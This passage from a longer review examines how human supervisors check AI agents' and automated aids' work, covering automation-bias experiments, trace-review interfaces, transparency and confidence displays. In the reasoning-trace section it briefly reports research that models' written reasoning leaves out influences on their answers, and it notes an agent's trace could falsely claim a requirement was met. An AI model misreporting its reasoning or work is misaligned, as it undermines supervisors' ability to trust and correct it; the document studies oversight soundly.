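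The researchers excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the reliable aid was wrong about a difficult shape. They took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But a person who trusted the aid completely would also have scored below half, so the results may leave out the people whom recommendations harmed most.

If the agent wrongly recommends approving a refund, the firm may lose 480 euros, whereas if it wrongly recommends holding one, a customer waits another day. The designers might therefore display only recommendations to hold, and give the supervisor plain status information when the agent would approve. But she would soon work out that the agent considered rows with no recommendation safe, and she might start approving them without reading them.

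## Whether supervisors open the detail and catch errors with it

A drill-down display prevents the duplicate refund only if the supervisor opens the customer's account and notices the store credit. In experiments that logged every click, people failed at both steps. But skipping a check isn't always a mistake, because some checks take more effort than they are worth.

### When a check pays

The rule *p* × *L* > *c* assumed that a check always prevents the loss. Real checks miss errors, so the rule needs another term. A check pays when

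*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *f* is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss from the error, and *c* is the effort the check takes.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each error that slips through takes 100 minutes to fix. A check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 minute, so the supervisor should make a check that takes 30 seconds but skip one that takes four minutes.

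A supervisor who skips the four-minute check will sometimes accept a wrong output, but she will save three minutes per task on average. At these rates, skipping is complacency if the check takes only 30 seconds, or if an error wastes more than 400 minutes.

The value of *f* depends on what the designers chose to show when the arrow is opened. For the duplicate refund, *f* is close to zero if the arrow opens only a longer version of the agent's own account.

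A check can also be worthwhile for the employer but not for the supervisor, because she spends the four minutes while the firm or a customer bears the loss. If the firm judges her by the number of requests she handles, she has a reason to skip checks that would benefit the firm, and a better screen won't change that.

### How much people open

The most detailed records of what people open come from a series of experiments by psychologists in Berlin, who used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students, who learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session. When a valve or sensor failed, a red warning light came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

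Fourteen students worked alone. The other 42 had an automated aid that named the fault. One version did only that, another also listed the actions to take, and a third carried them out once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

The simulation hid the tank levels, flow rates and histories that students could use to check the aid's diagnoses. Students had to click to see each one for ten seconds, so the log recorded everything they opened. The researchers worked out which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. They warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

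On average, the students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. This share did not fall significantly over two hours in which the aid was right 18 times in a row, although they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They checked less thoroughly when checking was harder, completing 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. On these hardest faults, students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

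A supervisor at work would probably open less of the detail than these students, who were paid volunteers with explicit instructions and only six faults to handle in each 40-minute block. Judged on time alone, the students may even have checked too much. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, someone might reasonably put the chance of an error at about 5%. A wrong repair added perhaps a minute or two of manual work, so a perfect check saved three to six seconds on average, and opening several readings probably took longer than that. In a real capsule, a wrong repair could kill people, so every check would be worth making.

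Few workplaces require supervisors to check every case. Alarm studies are closer to ordinary supervision when participants can act on an alarm, ignore it or open the raw data first. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) summarises four such experiments that Manzey and others published in 2014, set in the control room of a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the condition.

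In the first experiment, participants couldn't open the data, and they ignored many alarms when most were false. In the second, they could open it and ignored far fewer. This held in the third, where checking took more effort. In the fourth, participants had more to do on another task, and they ignored alarms again. Access to the data can therefore keep people from dismissing an unreliable system altogether, but only while they have time to look.

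Schuler also pooled the results of such studies. People checked the automation less often when it was more reliable, as they should under the inequality. The relationship seemed stronger when the system was silent than when it raised an alarm, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08). In Schuler's own experiments, people had to keep a symbol on target while an imperfect aid reported threats in a set of images. As they learned how reliable the aid was, they changed how often they checked it, and they gave up some accuracy on the images to focus more on the tracking. Scoring only the image task would have made them look complacent.

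However, they learned from feedback after every trial, which a supervisor of AI agents seldom gets. If she approves a duplicate refund, the customer may never mention it. She would then overestimate the agents' reliability and check less than she should according to the inequality.

### Does a shorter summary discourage checking?

A supervisor might also leave the detail closed because the summary looks complete. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this with 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, acting as recruiters. In each of two tasks, they used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job, and had up to ten minutes to choose five.

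One group saw a single percentage for each applicant on the dashboard's top level. The other group saw three ratings, for education, abilities and personality. Both could open pages about each applicant's background, further pages of detail and a transcript of a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers planted three mistakes in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by going below the top level.

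People with the single percentage spent about 40% less time on the top level than people with three ratings. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many pages they opened below it or how long they spent there. They also chose about equally well. The single-percentage group averaged 4.2 and 4.3 suitable applicants out of five in the two tasks, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the three-ratings group.

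Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless advise against highly aggregated data. Their results give little support for this advice, since the shorter summary saved time on the top level without measurable harm, but they don't show that the shorter summary is safe. Most participants scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference, and ten applicants in ten minutes is a much lighter load than a supervisor of six agents might face.

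In the same experiment, people who opened more pages about individual applicants made better choices, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.49. Opening the pages may not be the cause, because careful people might both open more pages and choose better for other reasons.

A randomized comparison within the same experiment is more informative. The researchers warned one group that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. In the first task, this group opened 15 pages of detail on average, against eight for a group without the warning. In the second task, they opened more of the chatbot transcripts. But most other measures of checking did not differ significantly, and neither did the quality of the choices. The warned group averaged 4.4 suitable applicants in both tasks, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 for the unwarned group. Their opinion of their own decisions did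 rise, from 3.7 to 4.3 on a five-point scale.

### Looking without noticing

The Berlin experiment shows that someone can open the right data and still miss the error. At the end of the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 18 of the 42 students with the aid ordered the wrong repair. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong, so the fault's difficulty explains few of these commission errors.

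Six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault made the error, compared with seven of the 14 whose aid also recommended actions. This is not evidence that a status display protects people better than a command display, although a considerable difference could go undetected in groups this small.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. Students who caught the error slowed down when the data contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. The two groups had spent the same time per reading in the earlier blocks, so a manager could not have used those logs to predict who would miss the error.

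In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey examined what such people had taken in. They gave 88 other engineering students the version of the aid that carried out repairs. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. They then asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had been.

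Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been much lower. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

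Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people keep checking but stop processing what they find. The questions came after the decision, though, so it is also possible that a student noticed a low flow, dismissed it, accepted the diagnosis and later remembered a reading that fitted the choice. In the 2012 experiment, successful students spent longer on each reading, which favours the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

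Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data they needed. In two earlier experiments by Elin Bahner and others at the same institute, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. By contrast, most of those who did had not checked it properly, according to Manzey and colleagues. Skitka's explanation, that people make commission errors because they don't look at the gauges, seems to account for many of these errors but not all.

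People can overlook a contradiction even when they don't have to open any further detail to see it. In *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, Morar (2018) showed 16 engineering students a simulated traffic-control screen with four panels, all visible at once. The computer recommended a change to the traffic lights on a ramp leading to a main road. Students were supposed to accept it only if it suited the traffic shown on a graph and all four panels referred to the same ramp.

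Three of the students did as well as professional traffic controllers from Grenoble, who answered 97% to 100% of cases correctly. The other 13 were good at spotting bad recommendations, but they answered correctly in only about one case in eight when the recommendation was right but the panels referred to different ramps.

Morar tracked the eyes of seven students, five of them from the weaker group. These five typically looked at nearly all the panels, but they spent much more time on the graph than on the two panels that served only to show whether the ramp numbers matched. They may have considered that comparison unimportant or forgotten they were supposed to make it. A supervisor could similarly read a return policy and the agent's reasons carefully but fail to notice that the account on the screen belonged to another customer.

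A firm that requires supervisors to open every account before approving a payment therefore can't rely on its logs to show whether they read the accounts. It would have to ask for something that only a person who had read the account would know, or plant errors and count how many the supervisors catch.

### Checking the work of a web-browsing agent

While the students in Berlin needed a handful of numbers, someone checking an AI agent's work may need to find one wrong assumption in pages of text and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this in three small experiments with Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

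Participants in the first experiment had the agent's full trace. They ran three tasks at once, to encourage the multitasking that many of them expected to do with such agents. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list certain recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

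The most common error in the aquarium task was easy to miss. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which also affected the price.

Many participants read only the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time if wrong answers tend to look wrong, but an estimated ticket price looks the same as a real one. Others didn't check even when they had a reason to, such as one participant who saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

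The trace itself discouraged checking. Participants found its text, plans and screenshots long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. The researchers therefore designed three shorter presentations:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps, with links to screenshots;
- a citation summary, which explained the answer in a short text with links to the supporting screenshots;
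- a specification, which listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

In the second experiment, twelve people used each design to judge finished tasks. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the first experiment. The agent had got two of every three tasks wrong. Participants could still open the full trace. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

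| Design | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart may have done worst because it directed attention to the agent's method. Participants who accepted a wrong output often explained that the steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow reasonable steps and still take a wrong figure from a page. The specification instead led people to check whether the answer met each requirement. They liked its list of assumptions because it showed them choices they would not have thought to question.

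These percentages are very uncertain. Each figure for wrong outputs comes from 23 judgements, of which nine were correct with the flowchart (39%) and 15 with the specification (65%). If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. Each design was also tested on its own three tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier.

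Participants disagreed about which design they preferred. Eight of them ranked the designs and the full trace by how well each would support checking, and the full trace ranked slightly highest on average because of its detail. But when all twelve ranked the four by overall preference, the full trace came last.

The third experiment combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant line of the trace and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this linked overview and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the outputs were wrong.

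Participants judged 77% of the outputs correctly with the overview (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48). The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, so the overview did not help this group catch more errors. The difference came from two right outputs that participants rejected with the ordinary trace.

The overview made people more confident when they accepted a wrong output, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. People who correctly rejected a wrong output took an average of 230 seconds with the overview and 271 with the ordinary trace.

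The intervals around these effects are also wide. The overview's effect on accuracy was 0.18 in units of the spread between individual results, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study is compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. The interval for the time saved on correctly rejected outputs includes zero, and the interval for the increase in false confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it.

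The researchers also made the summaries and highlights by hand, so nobody tested whether software could produce equally good ones. Both were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the overview showed a tick. A checklist that other software filled in from independent evidence might help people catch more errors, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

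Even these results probably overstate how well people supervise AI in everyday use. Participants had a browser, and many of them redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the differences between the displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in ordinary life. On average, they took nearly four minutes per output and caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones. When half of the outputs are wrong, such a check is worth the time if an error would waste more than about 14 minutes. If only 2% were wrong, an error would have to waste nearly six hours. Errors in most everyday errands would waste far less than that, so many users would be right to leave the trace closed.

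### Getting people to use the detail

Since a long check seldom saves time overall when errors are rare, designers can make checks quicker or help people choose which cases to check. The inequality shows how much time each change would save. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks, gets 20 of them wrong, and each undetected error wastes 100 minutes. Checks catch half of the errors in the tasks they cover. The firm could also use software that flags 16 of the 20 wrong tasks, along with 98 of the 980 right ones. The table gives the minutes saved after subtracting checking time.

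| Tasks checked | Four-minute checks | 30-second checks |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −3,000 | +500 |
| The 114 flagged | +344 | +743 |

A flagged task has a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for tasks overall, so even a four-minute check is worthwhile. For a task without a flag, the chance is about 0.5%, and even a 30-second check isn't worthwhile. But if supervisors skip the unflagged tasks, nobody then checks the four wrong ones that the software failed to flag. If one of those could do serious harm, the firm would want to check that kind of task every time.

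The 30-second check would save about as many minutes as the four-minute check that found half the errors in flagged tasks, even if it found only a quarter of them. But it would catch four errors instead of eight, so it makes sense only where errors are easy to repair.

A cue can also point to the contradiction itself. The Berlin students who remembered the nitrogen flow as normal had clicked on the right reading, so quicker access would not have helped them. They might have noticed the problem if the display had shown the expected flow beside the actual one. Morar concludes from further experiments that an interface's appearance can have a stronger effect on whether people seek more information than the effort of getting it does.

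Seeing an aid fail seems to make people more careful. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Among the students who then saw 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. When the aid failed at the end, two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

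The students' trust recovered over those 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have missed the lasting effect of the early failure. The session lasted about two hours at most, so the experiment doesn't show whether one bad experience would still make a supervisor careful a month later.

All the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure helped in a way that the warning alone had not. But the benefit may be limited to the kind of failure that people experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while the others only heard that it might fail. The first group later made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully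 or make fewer commission errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students still followed the aid after seeing it fail. But the results also suggest that the right kind of practice can make commission errors rarer, at least for a few hours.

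Kupfer and colleagues propose building such practice into the job by planting errors and pointing out the ones that people miss. At the refund desk, the software could add one false request a day to the queue and block the payment if the supervisor approved it. Each planted error would take some of her time, and she might come to think that the agents fail more often than they do, but the firm would learn how many errors she catches. It would need to plant unreported problems as well as wrong recommendations, or she might learn to question what the agents propose without ever opening the detail behind a row that stays green.

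## Whether showing the AI's reasons and confidence helps

A supervisor who has no time to open the customer's account can still read the agent's reasons if they appear in the row. Reasons can reveal a gap that the supervisor would miss in a bare recommendation, but they also take time to read and can make a wrong recommendation sound right. Researchers have found both effects, and which one they find seems to depend largely on whether the person can compare the reasons with something else.

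### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments on this question use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. As Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, explains, the model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness and has one level of transparency each for noticing, understanding and predicting. Applied to the lamp refund, with each level added to the one before, it might look like this:

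| Level | What it adds | Text in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and proposed action | "Settle lamp return: refund 480 euros to card" |
| 2 | Reasons | "Lamp received within 30 days; no earlier refund among card payments" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, often with its uncertainty | "Customer has the money on Thursday; return settled in full; 95% confident" |

Level 1 adds little to what the supervisor could see in the original row. Level 2 gives her a chance to catch the mistake, because it mentions only card payments and she might remember that the firm sometimes gives store credit instead. The level 3 prediction, "settled in full", is false because the firm would be paying the customer twice. The agent based this prediction on the same incomplete records as its recommendation, so the prediction repeats the mistake and makes it sound more certain.

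### Why the reviews reach different conclusions

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the most favourable of the large reviews. It covers 17 experiments in areas such as military drones, aviation, self-driving cars and nuclear power. In six, people accepted or rejected proposals from the automation. In five, they supervised it and intervened when necessary, and in the other six they only watched it.

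The reviewers describe a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people judged proposals or supervised the system. Workload rose in only two experiments. In one, people looked at the displays for longer at a time. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, perhaps because people had more text to read. In 12 of the 17 experiments, participants were not experts in the task, and some samples were as small as ten.

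Two other reviews pooled results statistically. The first is *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023). Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite it among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. But in the second, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

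Her result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same, while Rajabiyazdi estimated an average effect. Suppose the true effect of transparency varies from task to task, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, in units of the spread between individual scores. About 73% of studies would examine a task where transparency helps, so a list of results would look favourable. But even if each study measured its own effect perfectly, the average of ten such studies would have a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.66, which doesn't rule out an average effect of zero.

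The reviews also covered different outcomes. A display can improve someone's understanding of what a robot is doing without improving their decisions, and only the decisions count as task performance.

If effects do vary this much, a designer gains more from knowing what makes transparency succeed or fail than from knowing the average effect. In the five studies covered by Bhaskara's earlier review, showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of the experiments further information made it worse.

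### Automation that runs a whole procedure

The most realistic experiments used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them. In the first two, the automation consisted of controllers, protection systems and small automatic programs, each acting on one part of the plant. Crews can easily overlook such automation on an ordinary display. The transparent displays marked automatic activity next to the component it affected and gave further detail on separate pages.

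According to van de Merwe and colleagues, this transparency helped crews respond faster to disturbances, detect more deviations and complete more of their goals. The operators also found the work less complex. Their self-rated situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the system announced both which equipment had failed and why, while announcing only what had failed made no difference.

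In the third experiment, the automation carried out the start-up procedure for the whole plant while the crew monitored it and stepped in at interruptions. With low transparency, the operators had to infer what the automation was doing from the plant's readings. With high transparency, they also had dedicated displays that listed its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. These displays did not improve the operators' situation awareness, workload or success in achieving goals. Operators who had the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the system's information.

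One possible explanation is that a crew that can read a tidy list of the automation's steps has less reason to look at temperatures and pressures, and the list may not show that something has gone wrong. In the first two experiments, some of the information about the automation appeared beside the plant readings, so crews looking at one also saw the other. But the third experiment also used a different kind of automation and a different task, so the results can't show which change mattered.

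The third experiment most resembles supervising an AI agent, which also carries out a long series of steps and keeps a list of them. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to this kind of automation. Their result also suggests that the firm could change the refund desk's display by putting "agent checked card payments only" beside the customer's payments and credits, instead of in a separate log of the agent's activity.

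### Comparing the reasons with the evidence

Tatasciore and colleagues tested transparency in conditions that favoured it. In their simulation, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each factor had a weight, and a map showed conditions, such as rain, that would change the vehicles' figures. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned which choice was correct.

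For half the missions, the aid showed only how it weighted the three factors. For the other half, it also showed its working in bar charts, with a symbol for each condition it had included. The screen then contained both the aid's reasons and the evidence needed to check them. If the aid had left out the rain, participants could see the rain on the map but not on the chart. If it had estimated the effect of the rain incorrectly, the chart showed the incorrect number.

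| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias towards agreeing | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

In 100 missions, the extra information led to about four more correct decisions, nearly all because the students accepted good advice more often. They still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. The students became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more willing to agree. If their willingness to agree had stayed the same, the improvement in telling right from wrong should have raised the share of wrong recommendations they rejected by about five percentage points.

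Making four more correct decisions in 100, faster and with less effort, is a clear benefit for someone who chooses vehicles. It is less useful to a supervisor whose main job is to stop an agent's mistakes. Results on wrong advice also vary between studies. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency helped people reject wrong proposals as well as accept right ones. In a 2021 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, however, people with more transparency rejected fewer wrong proposals and became worse at telling them from right ones.

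In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) used a similar task and let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. They also varied how much money depended on each decision. When more was at stake, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. More transparency made them use the calculator less but did not make their decisions more accurate.

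Loft and colleagues count the reduction in checking as a benefit. The rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *f* × *L* > *c* supports this view, because participants used the calculator less and decided about as well. But people who are used to reading an aid's reasons instead of checking its advice are poorly prepared to catch a mistake that the reasons don't reveal, such as the duplicate refund. The experiment also suggests that stating the stakes can increase checking. A line such as "cannot be reversed after 11:00" might help the supervisor more than another sentence about why the refund is within policy.

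### Which tasks and readers benefit

People differ in how much they can use the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which the aid offered no, medium or high transparency. Participants with better attention control, roughly the ability to focus on relevant information and process it, used the aid more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning, but those with poorer attention control did not benefit.

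This could help explain why average effects vary so much between studies, since two studies of the same display could get different results just because they recruited different people. If transparency helps only people who can concentrate on it, it may also stop helping anyone who is interrupted every minute or is at the end of a long shift, though the experiment did not test this. A supervisor of six agents could be interrupted or tired for much of the day.

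Professional experience may make the information easier to use. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, concerns software that steers ships to avoid collisions. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, designed layers of information about the system's reasoning, and tested the design with 34 navigators. Showing them this information affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, and he recommends it for supervisors of autonomous ships.

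A navigator can check the software's reasons more easily than many supervisors of AI agents can, because ships follow shared rules about who gives way and the display shows their positions and courses. If the software gives a reason such as "the other vessel must give way", the navigator can compare it with the traffic. Even so, Tatasciore and colleagues conclude from this line of work that designers should be careful with transparency where decisions are urgent, as they can be at sea.

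The evidence for transparency is therefore strongest when a person judges one proposal at a time, can see the relevant information on the same screen, and has the attention and knowledge to check the proposal against it. The evidence also supports showing experts what small pieces of automation are doing in a plant they already understand. It is weaker for an agent that carries out a long procedure by itself, and for readers too busy to do more than skim the agent's reasons.

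### Confidence displays and graded alarms

A busy supervisor might get more from a single confidence figure. If the agent marked each recommendation as 60% or 90% certain, she could spend her time on the less certain ones. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this too, by showing about half of their participants every recommendation labelled either "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". The researchers told them that these meant 60% and 90%, and the labels were accurate.

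Participants used the labels, but the labels didn't help. Those who had them made the right choice in about 85 missions out of 100, compared with about 84 for those who did not. When the aid was only somewhat confident, participants rejected more of its wrong recommendations and also more of its right ones:

| Label on the recommendation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
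| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

A low-confidence label mostly made participants more willing to disagree with the aid, rather than prompting them to study its working more closely and so judge the mission better. Adding the bar charts did not change this.

Confidence labels also make some mistakes harder to catch, because people check less carefully when the label is high. An agent that never opened the store-credit page would have no evidence against the refund, so it would probably give the duplicate refund a high confidence label. Tatasciore and colleagues warn about this kind of case, in which the automation lacks some of the information.

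Other studies have had better results. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did better with graded alarms than with alarms that had only two states. A graded alarm might report a reading as "ok", "potentially too high" or "too high". In McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) study of aircraft icing, pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case followed fewer of its wrong recommendations than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw the confidence information rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

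A confidence label is most useful if it changes what the person should do, and this is one way the two studies differed. In the icing study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected it would be correct in three cases out of four. In the vehicle experiment, even the less confident advice was right 60% of the time, so rejecting all of it would have made matters worse.

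The other difference is that participants in the alarm experiments had to divide their time between two tasks, while the students choosing vehicles had only one. Suppose a supervisor gets 100 alarms, of which 40 are genuine, and has time to check only 40. If all the alarms look alike, she finds about 16 of the genuine ones. If a graded system marks 40 alarms as serious and 32 of those are genuine, she can check those 40 and find 32. If she had time to check all 100, she would find all 40 genuine alarms with or without the grades.

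This suggests that confidence information is more useful for sorting a long queue than for deciding a single case. The confidence grades still have to be accurate. If the mistakes the agents make most confidently are also the most serious, sorting the queue by the agents' own confidence would put those mistakes at the bottom.

### Explanations of machine-learning advice

Machine learning researchers have also asked whether explaining an AI's advice helps, and early hopes were high. An explanation might highlight the words in a review that led a program to call it negative, or the area of an X-ray that suggested pneumonia. Researchers hoped that a person who saw the program relying on the wrong words or the wrong area would know not to trust it.

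Showing the AI's reasons often didn't help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models. The advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and image explanations that could have exposed the bias did not significantly reduce the harm. Clinicians can only use an explanation to spot bias if they know what a biased explanation looks like.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026)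 combines this account with Fok and Weld's (2024) argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

In terms of the inequality, a useful explanation makes a check easier or more likely to find the error. For the duplicate refund, a line about the store credit, taken from the customer's account, would do both. The explanation "Refund is within policy because the lamp arrived on day 12" would not help the supervisor check for a duplicate, however clearly it is written.

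However, showing people the evidence for an AI's claims may not change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed the claims in a language model's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on the model significantly less in their writing. They may have lacked the time to act on their doubts while learning a new tool. A designer who measured only trust would have concluded that the interface made people more careful.

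### Reasoning shown to people who know better

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some products show users the whole chain or a summary. Developers introduced these chains to make the models more accurate rather than to help supervisors. The chains may also leave out influences on the answer, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports.

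Supervisors often contribute most by knowing something the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. In their online experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and earned money for each correct prediction of whether a candidate would be hired. They made one prediction by themselves and another after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short chain of reasoning, and a third saw a longer one.

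In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight of the three. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, rounds 21–40 | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
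| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they had already made their own decision and knew that the AI lacked the most important fact. Someone who knew about the lamp customer's store credit might similarly defer to an agent's fluent explanation of the returns policy.

The loss was fairly small, and the table may overstate it. Chen and colleagues also found that seeing the reasoning helped people slightly in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was usually right, so the groups that saw it started higher and had less to gain. All three groups still benefited a lot from the extra rating.

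The short and long versions had almost the same effect on agreement. But the researchers had shortened the model's original output even for the long version, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to the full text.

### Longer and more structured traces

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 participants each solve ten logic problems of the kind used in law-school admission tests, with an AI that got about half of them right. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw the answers with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

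The researchers had predicted that reasoning in any form would improve performance. People who saw summaries of the reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more, but solved the problems no better. People who saw the full traces did worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups overestimated how well they had done, the full-trace group most of all.

The result for summaries is more reliable because both groups used the same model. The full-trace group used a different model because the first model's complete reasoning was not available. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the models' writing could still have differed in clarity. The button was another difference. The experiment therefore can't show that length alone made people perform worse.

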